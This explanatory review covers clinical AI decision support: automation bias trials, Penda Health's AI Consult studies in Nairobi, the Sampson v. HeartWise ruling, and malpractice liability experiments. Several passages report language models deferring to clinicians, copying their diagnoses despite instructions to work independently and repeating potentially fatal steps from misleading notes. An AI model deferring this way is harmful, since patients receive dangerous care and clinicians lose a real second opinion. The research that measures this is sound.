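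This may be partly because the doctors didn't know how to use the AI, since about a third had never used generative AI before. Later trials have mostly been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises them, reporting that GPT-4 gave a modest improvement in a trial of patient-care tasks and that the gains may be larger when doctors are trained or when the software guides them through a structured exchange.

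It has been harder to get doctors with AI to perform as well as AI alone. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians, who each worked on some cases unaided and on others with an AI system. The system raised their scores by 12.9 points out of 100, but its own plans scored 19.1 points higher than the assisted physicians' plans, despite being shorter. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of similar work, concludes that clinicians with AI don't consistently do better than AI alone, and that the evidence is still preliminary.

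Such comparisons probably make the software look better than it is. The lung cancer score measured how many of the experts' requirements a plan mentioned. Language models are very good at including many items, whereas a doctor may leave one out because she thinks it obvious or not worth doing. Some of the researchers also work for Medlinker, which helped build the system. Even so, the gaps are large, and the marking scheme probably doesn't explain all of them.

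### Who should go first

If seeing the AI's answer first anchors doctors, they could commit to their own answer before seeing it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders, testing 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, on the vignettes used by Goh and colleagues. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers first, using ordinary resources, then pasted them into the system and could revise them after reading its response. In both groups the software, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, could also compare the two analyses and discuss the comparison.

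Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%, and those who answered on their own before seeing it scored 82%. The second group's initial answers, which served as the baseline, had scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly, the group that saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher.

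That result doesn't favour making the doctor assess the case first, but the AI's advice was usually good, and being anchored to good advice is an advantage. Everett and her colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show which order would better protect a doctor against a bad recommendation. After the physicians in the second group read the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A second look at the case might have produced some of those improvements without any AI.

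Unlike a box on a mammogram, a language model can also be anchored by the physician's answer. Everett's team examined 29 cases from each group. The software's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it was not given her answer, and in 48% when it was, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently. A physician who receives that second opinion may think the software has confirmed her diagnosis when it has partly copied it.

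Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 difficult published cases through 21 configurations of eight language models, with or without notes from an imaginary clinician. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the true one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. Of the steps that reviewers judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78%, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11%.

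Better models are less suggestible, but a doctor in a clinic usually doesn't choose the model or its settings. It is safer for the doctor and the model each to record an answer before seeing the other's, as the safety net in German breast screening already requires. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" into an ordinary chat window has formed an independent opinion but can no longer get one from the model.

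### Remedies for automation bias

One remedy is to have doctors answer before they see the AI's advice, though the evidence for it is mixed. Another is training, but the physicians in Qazi's first trial had all taken the 20-hour course, and the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. The course plainly wasn't enough, though without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it helped.

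Showing doctors the reliability of the advice has worked better so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 72 trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic general expectation. The second was a green, amber or red rating for each case, which the researchers calculated by averaging the judgements of three different language models. The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

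This result is encouraging but may be hard to repeat in practice. The researchers inserted the errors by hand, and another language model may detect these more easily than errors that language models tend to make themselves. If all three raters shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green and the physician would have one more reason to accept it. The physicians also saw the two cues together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. A general accuracy figure takes almost no effort to display, while a rating from three other models requires running and maintaining them.

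According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explaining an AI's suggestions doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong suggestions more. Rosbach and colleagues included explanations in their display, and they suspect that these made the participants rely on the software more.

Some remedies have had little testing. Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce the bias. If so, legal liability could make doctors more careful as well as compensate patients. But his experiment didn't vary accountability, and a doctor who fears liability might agree with the software to protect herself. Models can also lose accuracy when given misleading notes. Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly telling the model that the clinician was unsure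 restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tried.

### Loss of skill after regular use of AI

All these remedies depend on the doctor being able to find the right answer if she pays attention. Working with AI for long enough may weaken that ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

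In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In those later unaided examinations, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One plausible explanation is that they had got used to waiting for the software to flag things, and searched less actively when it was off.

The study was observational, however, and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to skill. Examinations with the software had a detection rate of about 25%, lower than that of unaided examinations before the software was introduced. Lost skill alone can't easily explain this drop, since the doctors had the software to help them, and it suggests that the patients or the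 working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, though it may be long enough to lose a habit, which would be easier to restore.

The study only measured how doctors did with the software switched off, so it doesn't show that they lost the ability to override wrong advice. But a doctor who no longer finds adenomas by herself won't notice when the software has missed one. A hospital could test for this loss of skill fairly cheaply by having its doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking the results, preferably starting before it buys the software.

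### From experiments to clinics

The exact percentages in these experiments shouldn't be applied to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, makes this point about the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product they use every day. Three in ten of the suggestions in its main set were wrong, as were half of the recommendations offered to physicians in the planted-error groups of Qazi's trials.

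These experiments could make doctors look better or worse at catching wrong advice than they are in practice. Because errors are frequent, participants who notice one absurd suggestion may become suspicious of the rest, whereas a doctor whose software has been right for months has little reason to be on guard. But no patient suffers if a participant is careless, and Rosbach and colleagues accept that their pathologists may have taken less care than they would at work. Vignettes also supply the relevant facts. In a consultation a doctor has to discover them, which gives her more chances to make mistakes and to notice that the advice doesn't fit the patient.

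How people respond to wrong advice probably depends a great deal on what they expect from the tool. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial saw many false alarms and dismissed most of them. People who use a language model that gives a sensible answer nearly every time learn to accept what it says. They would then often accept its rare mistakes too, but because the habit serves them well on most days, it would be hard to call any single instance careless.

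Some older evidence comes from actual patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the wrong diagnoses led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

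## An AI check on consultations in Nairobi clinics

At Penda Health, which runs 16 affordable clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks the clinician's work. She writes down her findings and plan, and the tool comments on them during the visit. In most of the experiments described above, the doctor had to check the software's opinion instead. AI Consult uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which worked with Penda on a large study of the tool.

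Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who in Kenya study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of all ages with almost any complaint, often without a senior colleague to ask.

### From a button to an automatic check

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Some clinicians didn't click because they felt confident about the case. This is a weakness of any tool that gives advice only on request, because a clinician who is confident but wrong won't ask for it.

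The advice was mostly good, but clinicians didn't use it well. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians had adopted them at least in part in 67 of those visits (58%). The clinicians' own first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 (22%).

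There may be a simple explanation for why clinicians seemed to take bad advice and leave good advice. When the researchers reviewed the harmful recommendations rated most serious, they found that many were judgement calls, and that in most the model had failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician can "follow" advice like that by doing nothing, but she has to change her plan to follow a correction.

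The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, this version reads the record each time the clinician finishes a key field and moves on. The key fields cover the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The model receives everything the clinician has entered, a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good responses. It returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider.

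| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick, which needs no response |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | A pop-up, which she must view and acknowledge before continuing |

Only red interrupts her. Once she has acknowledged the pop-up, she can change her plan or keep it. If she changes something, the tool runs again, and the red will probably turn yellow or green once she has dealt with the problem.

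In one case, a clinician saw a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic. The tool returned a red warning because the stool test had found no parasites and nothing else in the notes justified the drug. The clinician removed the metronidazole and kept the rest.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable.

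Penda also had to limit alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they begin to dismiss them without reading. In early tests the tool gave red warnings whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. The warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to take notes very differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold and kept red for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse. Engineers also fixed a fault that made the tool run again whenever a clinician acknowledged a red warning, which could set off a series of pop-ups about unfinished notes. Some irritations remained. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

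### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied about 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool, so 57 had it and 49 did not. The first month was for getting used to the tool, and the main results come from the next seven weeks.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the anonymized records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI.

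Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, by the panel's standard, about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%.

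The panel could judge only what the clinicians had written, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, notes by clinicians with the tool had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping. This is most likely for errors in history-taking, which fell by 32%, and less plausible for a case like the metronidazole prescription. The panel's physicians also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit had a diagnostic error was 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

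Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards, presumably because they got the medicines they wanted.

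OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel, and took part in the analysis and reporting. All but one of the 18 authors work for OpenAI or Penda, and both organisations stood to benefit from a good result. Random assignment protects against some of this bias, as does a panel that didn't know which group each consultation belonged to. The team also published its analysis code. But it chose what to measure, and its measure was based on clinical notes, which suits a tool that reads them.

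### Red warnings left unresolved

Penda's managers most closely tracked what they called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category was red. They could calculate it for both groups because the tool also ran for the clinicians without access and stored its warnings without showing them to anyone.

At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings made almost no difference. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but was still 40% among the rest.

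In between, Penda had made the software faster, after finding that responses often arrived too late to be useful. From March, it also chose respected clinicians at each clinic to promote the tool, coached those who used it little, and told all clinicians with the tool their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, which suggests that these efforts mattered, though the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software. Among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, however, the left-in-red rate rose towards the end.

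The clinicians with the tool also began to receive fewer red warnings. The share of their visits in which a first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues see this as learning, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers suspected among Polish endoscopists. This is hopeful, but the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the tool accepts. Penda could test this by switching the tool off for some of them and having physicians rate their work.

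### A second trial and its null result

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a more independent test almost immediately afterwards, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. From April to July 2025, they tested version 2.0 of AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, in all 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and analysed the results for 9,347 patients.

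The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 (2.0%) without it. The mix of clinics that patients came from differed considerably between the two groups. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favoured the tool. But the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped patients.

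The trial doesn't show that the tool is useless either. The researchers had planned for an effect that would halve the failure rate. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Penda added no incentives to use the tool this time, which may have weakened its effect. Some officers in the comparison group may also have kept habits they learned from using the tool in the earlier study, which ended four days before this trial began.

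As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, reports this finding in its headline and the null result in its first sentence. The headline slightly overstates the improvement, since the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

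The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design, its analysis or the decision to publish. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### The record of an ignored warning

Penda's clinicians make every final decision, and in the trial they kept full responsibility for their patients' care. But the tool can let other people learn more about a mistake afterward. If a clinician misses a child's anaemia, ordinary notes show only that she didn't mention it. With AI Consult, the record may also show that she acknowledged a red warning about the anaemia and changed nothing.

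The first version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, and it kept less detailed records. The usage logs that Obong'o and colleagues analysed showed whether a clinician had asked for advice and how she rated it, but not whether she followed it.

The fuller record could protect a careful clinician by showing that she acted on a warning or had good reason to reject it. In the trial, a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who overrode one of those could use the record to show what the tool had recommended. A clinician who relied on a green response to show that her plan looked reasonable at the time would have a weak defence, because in the 2025 study physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green.

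The argument that the record exposes her seems stronger. The panel rated 92% of the red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so a Penda clinician can't say that most alerts were false, as a radiologist who rejected one in German breast screening could. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, including at least 484 in which they had fully or partly followed the advice. A clinician could therefore act on a warning and still have a record that looks bad.

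The record also contains the tool's reasons in full, but it includes the clinician's only if she stops to write them down, and the median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes. She may have seen or heard something she didn't record. An unresolved warning doesn't prove a mistake either. When the tool's last response on the diagnosis was red, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits. Researchers have separately tested whether jurors would be lenient toward a doctor who ignored a warning.

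Penda's ranking, like the fear of liability, could push a clinician to accept a warning she believes is wrong, because the left-in-red rate counts sound and careless overrides alike. Penda's managers knew a high rate could mean clinicians weren't seeing the warnings, weren't reading them or disagreed with them. They could ask physicians to review a sample of overrides to tell these causes apart, as the trial's panel did, and could then give clinicians credit for the sound ones.

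Two deaths during the 2025 study show how easily someone could misread the log. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. The log contains several red warnings to give oxygen and recheck the child's breathing. But this was early in the first month, when red warnings didn't always appear on screen and Penda wasn't yet tracking acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The other patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician in the comparison group. The tool produced red warnings for that patient too, but it was running silently, so the clinician couldn't have seen them.

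In both cases, the log is relevant to Penda's responsibility as well as the clinician's. Penda decided who would see the warnings, set the thresholds through its own instructions to the model, and built the tool with the company that supplies its records software. It is therefore both the deployer and a developer of the tool, while OpenAI supplies a general model that Penda could replace. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit, which left these choices largely to Penda. Penda's managers could also see which clinicians left the most warnings unresolved, so if one of those clinicians later harmed a patient by ignoring a warning, Penda would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known.

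## A heart-screening report before the Alabama Supreme Court

In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a case about a young man who died after a screening program marked his heart data "normal". It is one of the few American rulings on what a developer owes a patient when doctors make the final decision. The court decided which claims could go to trial and did not rule on whether anyone was negligent.

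The rule-based software labelled each test result normal or abnormal by comparing it with protocols a doctor had written. It didn't use machine learning, but lawyers still discuss the case in connection with AI, partly because courts don't seem to treat AI differently from older software, according to Mello and Guha (2024) in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*.

### From the ultrasound to a clean bill of health

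FindLaw has the full opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. Joshua Sampson was 29. His father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended the HeartWise screening programme. In August 2015 he went with his wife and mother to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic (the deployer) ran the programme under licence from HeartWise (the developer), a company in Austin, Texas.

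The programme consisted of up to 31 tests, including an electrocardiogram and a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The clinic's sonographer performed the ultrasound and took the measurements. The clinic then sent the numbers to Austin, where HeartWise staff entered them into the software. Its protocols came from Jay Cohn, a doctor at a cardiac screening centre at the University of Minnesota. HeartWise sent the report back without a doctor looking at it.

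Saylor reviewed the report, and in September a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital thickening of the heart muscle, which had fatally disrupted his heartbeat. His father had a different condition.

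Saylor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. He didn't think HeartWise had ever received them, so the software had only the sonographer's measurements. Saylor read the electrocardiogram himself and judged it normal. Nixon agreed, and so did a family doctor who testified for Sampson's widow. Her other expert, a cardiologist, said the recording was so poor that he would have asked for a new one.

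The opinion doesn't establish why the ultrasound data came out as normal. The sonographer may have measured wrongly, which would suggest that the clinic was responsible. HeartWise's staff may have mistyped a number, or the protocols may have set the wrong limits, and either mistake would suggest that HeartWise was responsible. It is also possible that every number was right but this limited test couldn't show the disease, which would raise the question of who chose it for this patient.

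A specialist who looked at the images might have caught any of the first three errors. Only the clinic could have arranged that, because it had the images and HeartWise had only numbers. So the doctors had the authority to disagree with the software and probably a practical way to check it, though as family doctors they might have needed a cardiologist's help.

### Two claims revived and two dismissed

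Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued for wrongful death in 2017. Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, so any award would punish the defendants rather than compensate her. She accused HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors of negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic of fraud. In September 2022, four days before trial, the judge gave all the defendants summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The Supreme Court reversed about half of that ruling.

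| Claim | Against | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | HeartWise | Dismissed | The widow had not alleged or shown a failure in any task that belonged to HeartWise |
| Negligence | The clinic and both doctors | Revived | They had never asked the judge to dismiss this claim |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived | There was enough evidence that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
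| Fraud | The clinic | Dismissed | Sampson had already arrived for his appointment when he saw its sign and brochures |

The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors on purely procedural grounds. The doctors had asked for summary judgment only on fraud, as they admitted on appeal. According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Chief Justice Parker and Justice Bryan dissented on this point, also on procedural grounds, because the widow should first have asked the trial judge to correct the mistake. Mello and Guha write that the case could proceed because of the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's result. The widow did allege roughly this, but the court never considered whether the allegation was sound. The ruling therefore isn't authority for the view that a doctor must check a program's result.

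The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. It began with the licence, which made HeartWise responsible for processing the reports and left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The widow argued that HeartWise still owed patients a duty of care, because a mistake in a report could foreseeably hurt them. She relied on an earlier case in which the court had allowed a jury to decide whether a vending-machine distributor should have foreseen that a child might be electrocuted.

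The court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But it said HeartWise could be responsible for only two kinds of mistake, entering the data wrongly and using inaccurate protocols, and the widow had alleged neither. She had accused the company of failing to read the tests correctly, detect the disease and refer her husband to a cardiologist, which were the doctors' responsibilities.

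She also had no evidence of a mistake by HeartWise, and her own experts hurt her case. The family doctor never testified that the report should have flagged a problem. The cardiologist, Joseph Salloum, said he was "not criticizing HeartWise" and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through a programme built for people in their fifties.

On appeal, the widow argued that HeartWise had designed its set of tests negligently. The court answered that she had not put this in her complaint and that neither expert had said it. It also reasoned that her allegations were about medical care, which Alabama deals with under a special malpractice statute, and both sides agreed that the statute didn't apply to HeartWise.

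### The licence and the missing design claim

HeartWise's licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors, was only part of the reason the negligence claim failed, and the company still had to face the fraud claim. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, a news report on the American Medical Association's campaign for legal protection, oversimplifies the case by saying that the developer wasn't held liable because of this licence. The summary in the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* says more carefully that, because of the licence, HeartWise owed no duty of care over interpreting scans and making diagnoses.

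The licence helped HeartWise by setting out the clinic's tasks, but it also set out HeartWise's own. If the widow had produced evidence that the protocols were wrong, a clause leaving the decision to the doctor might not have protected the company. The court didn't have to decide whether it would have, but its reasoning suggests that such a claim was at least possible.

For a design claim, she could have alleged that the limit for a "normal" measurement was too generous for a man of 29. She could also have alleged that the software needed a rule to stop the screening, or call for a full heart ultrasound, when a patient reported a parent's inherited heart disease. Or she could have argued that the report needed a warning that a normal result on this test didn't rule out a congenital condition. HeartWise could have made any of these changes before Sampson visited the clinic.

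A design claim would still have been hard to win. She would have needed an expert willing to criticise HeartWise, which Salloum had declined to do. She would also have had to prove that a better design would have led doctors to find the disease in time to implant a defibrillator, the treatment she said would have saved him. HeartWise could have argued that the clinic's failure to have anyone read the images was a superseding cause, but that argument would be weak if the clinic was using the report as HeartWise intended.

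Rule-based software makes this kind of claim easier, because an expert can read the rule and say what is wrong with it. A machine-learning model may have no such rule to examine. Mello and Guha found that people suing over software tend to lose when they can't identify a specific design defect, since showing that the program made an error isn't enough. A claim over hospital ordering software survived in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the plaintiffs could point to a confusing display that led doctors to think they had scheduled treatment when they hadn't.

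### Promises to patients

In court, HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, a tool whose results doctors interpret with their own expertise. The comparison isn't very good, because an X-ray normally produces an image that somebody has to read, while the clinic got a report with the word "normal" already on it.

HeartWise also described the programme differently to patients. Its brochure advertised a "Total Body Assessment" that "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. It also explained that the ultrasound measured only the left ventricle, and that an abnormal result might call for a fuller examination. But the widow's family-medicine expert doubted that patients would understand what a limited ultrasound leaves out. Sampson's mother remembered telling him in the waiting room that the tests covered everything.

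To prove fraud in Alabama, a plaintiff must show that the defendant misrepresented an important fact, that the victim reasonably relied on the misrepresentation, and that harm resulted. The court considered only reliance, because HeartWise hadn't disputed the other elements before the trial judge. The evidence came mainly from Sampson's mother, who thought the family had probably looked at HeartWise's website together before booking. But she also said that her son would have gone on his sister's recommendation alone, and she didn't know what he had read on the site.

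The majority thought a jury could reasonably find that the website had helped persuade him. Justice Cook disagreed, noting that Sampson had named his sister on the clinic's form as the way he heard about it and had left the "internet" box unticked. Cook's objection is strong, because looking at a website doesn't show reliance on a particular false statement in it. The claim would have been difficult to prove at trial. No later decision appears to have been published, so it isn't clear whether a jury heard the claim or the parties settled.

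Even so, the ruling shows why marketing can expose a developer to a separate claim. The licence divided responsibilities between two businesses. Sampson wasn't a party to it, but he could see the advertising. If a developer leaves all judgement to doctors in its contracts but tells patients that its product will find the right diagnosis, it may escape a negligence claim and still have to defend its advertising.

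Hogan Lovells advises companies to say clearly in their marketing and training that AI tools support independent medical judgement and don't replace it. This is sensible legal advice, and more modest advertising might have led the Sampsons to ask for a cardiologist, but a disclaimer alone doesn't ensure that anyone reviews a scan.

A company that promises humans will make decisions can also be sued for breaking that promise. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a suit against a large American health insurer over an algorithm used in coverage decisions. The insurer had promised in its policies that clinical staff would make those decisions. Because of that promise, a federal court let breach-of-contract claims go ahead, and it later ordered the insurer to disclose a wide range of information about the algorithm.

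The guide also mentions the learned-intermediary doctrine, a defence that may protect a developer when a clinician independently evaluates the software's output. A court applying that condition would have to ask what the clinician did. On the *Sampson* facts, Saylor's review of the report might count as an evaluation, but it would be harder to call it independent with respect to the ultrasound.

### Few rulings on diagnostic software

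Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found only 51 decisions that dealt with physical injuries from AI or other software, some of which didn't involve health care. The outcomes also varied. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design claims because it didn't regard an algorithm as a product, but other courts have let negligence claims against developers proceed.

The position has changed little since then. Hogan Lovells still finds little case law on injuries from AI health tools, and Chambers reported in August 2026 that such claims are governed mainly by ordinary malpractice law. No published American ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide who is liable when a doctor using AI makes a wrong diagnosis. The tools are fairly new, and lawsuits are slow. The *Sampson* ruling came almost eight years after the death. Meanwhile, developers and hospitals can agree in indemnity clauses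 who will pay.

Some of the newer suits involve no doctor. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in California in July 2026, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT told him his symptoms weren't serious, and that its recovery plan kept him immobile and led to a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. His claims include defective design and failure to warn, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. The design claim was missing in *Sampson*, and here OpenAI can't argue that a clinic had agreed to make the final decision.

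## Mock jurors and the doctor who overrides AI

Because there are so few court rulings, legal scholars have used ordinary malpractice law to predict what would happen to a doctor who overrides AI. Other researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. By the scholars' reasoning, the AI's advice would hardly affect the verdict, but the mock jurors gave it a lot of weight.

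### Standard care as the safest course

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) sorted the possible cases by whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. In their example, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one for a woman with ovarian cancer, and the doctor either gives the recommended dose or rejects it and gives the other.

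| AI's advice | Right for the patient? | Doctor's response | Care given | Patient harmed? | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Right | Follows | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Right | Rejects | Non-standard | Yes | **Yes** |
| Standard | Wrong | Follows | Standard | Yes | No |
| Standard | Wrong | Rejects | Non-standard | No | No |
| Non-standard | Right | Follows | Non-standard | No | No |
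| Non-standard | Right | Rejects | Standard | Yes | No |
| Non-standard | Wrong | Follows | Non-standard | Yes | **Yes** |
| Non-standard | Wrong | Rejects | Standard | No | No |

In four rows, the patient suffers no injury and so has no claim. In the other four, the doctor is liable only if she departed from standard care, whatever the AI advised. A doctor who always gives standard care is therefore not liable in any row, including the one where the AI correctly recommended something else and the patient was injured because the doctor ignored it.

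This gives her a reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway. The software would then not help the patients who might gain most from it, those for whom the standard treatment is wrong.

Price and his co-authors expected courts to accept AI advice as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting it, according to HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization*. One reason is that malpractice law usually protects doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession, so those who kept to the older practice would be safe for some time.

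The table is better suited to choosing between treatments than to reading a scan. No rule of standard care determines whether a faint patch is blood. A court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the blood, and even competent radiologists sometimes miss things.

### Jurors and the chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, used the ovarian cancer case in an experiment. In March 2020 they gave each person in a nationally representative sample of American adults one of four versions of the case, and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. The software recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable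 physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples from 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts have no lay jury for these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

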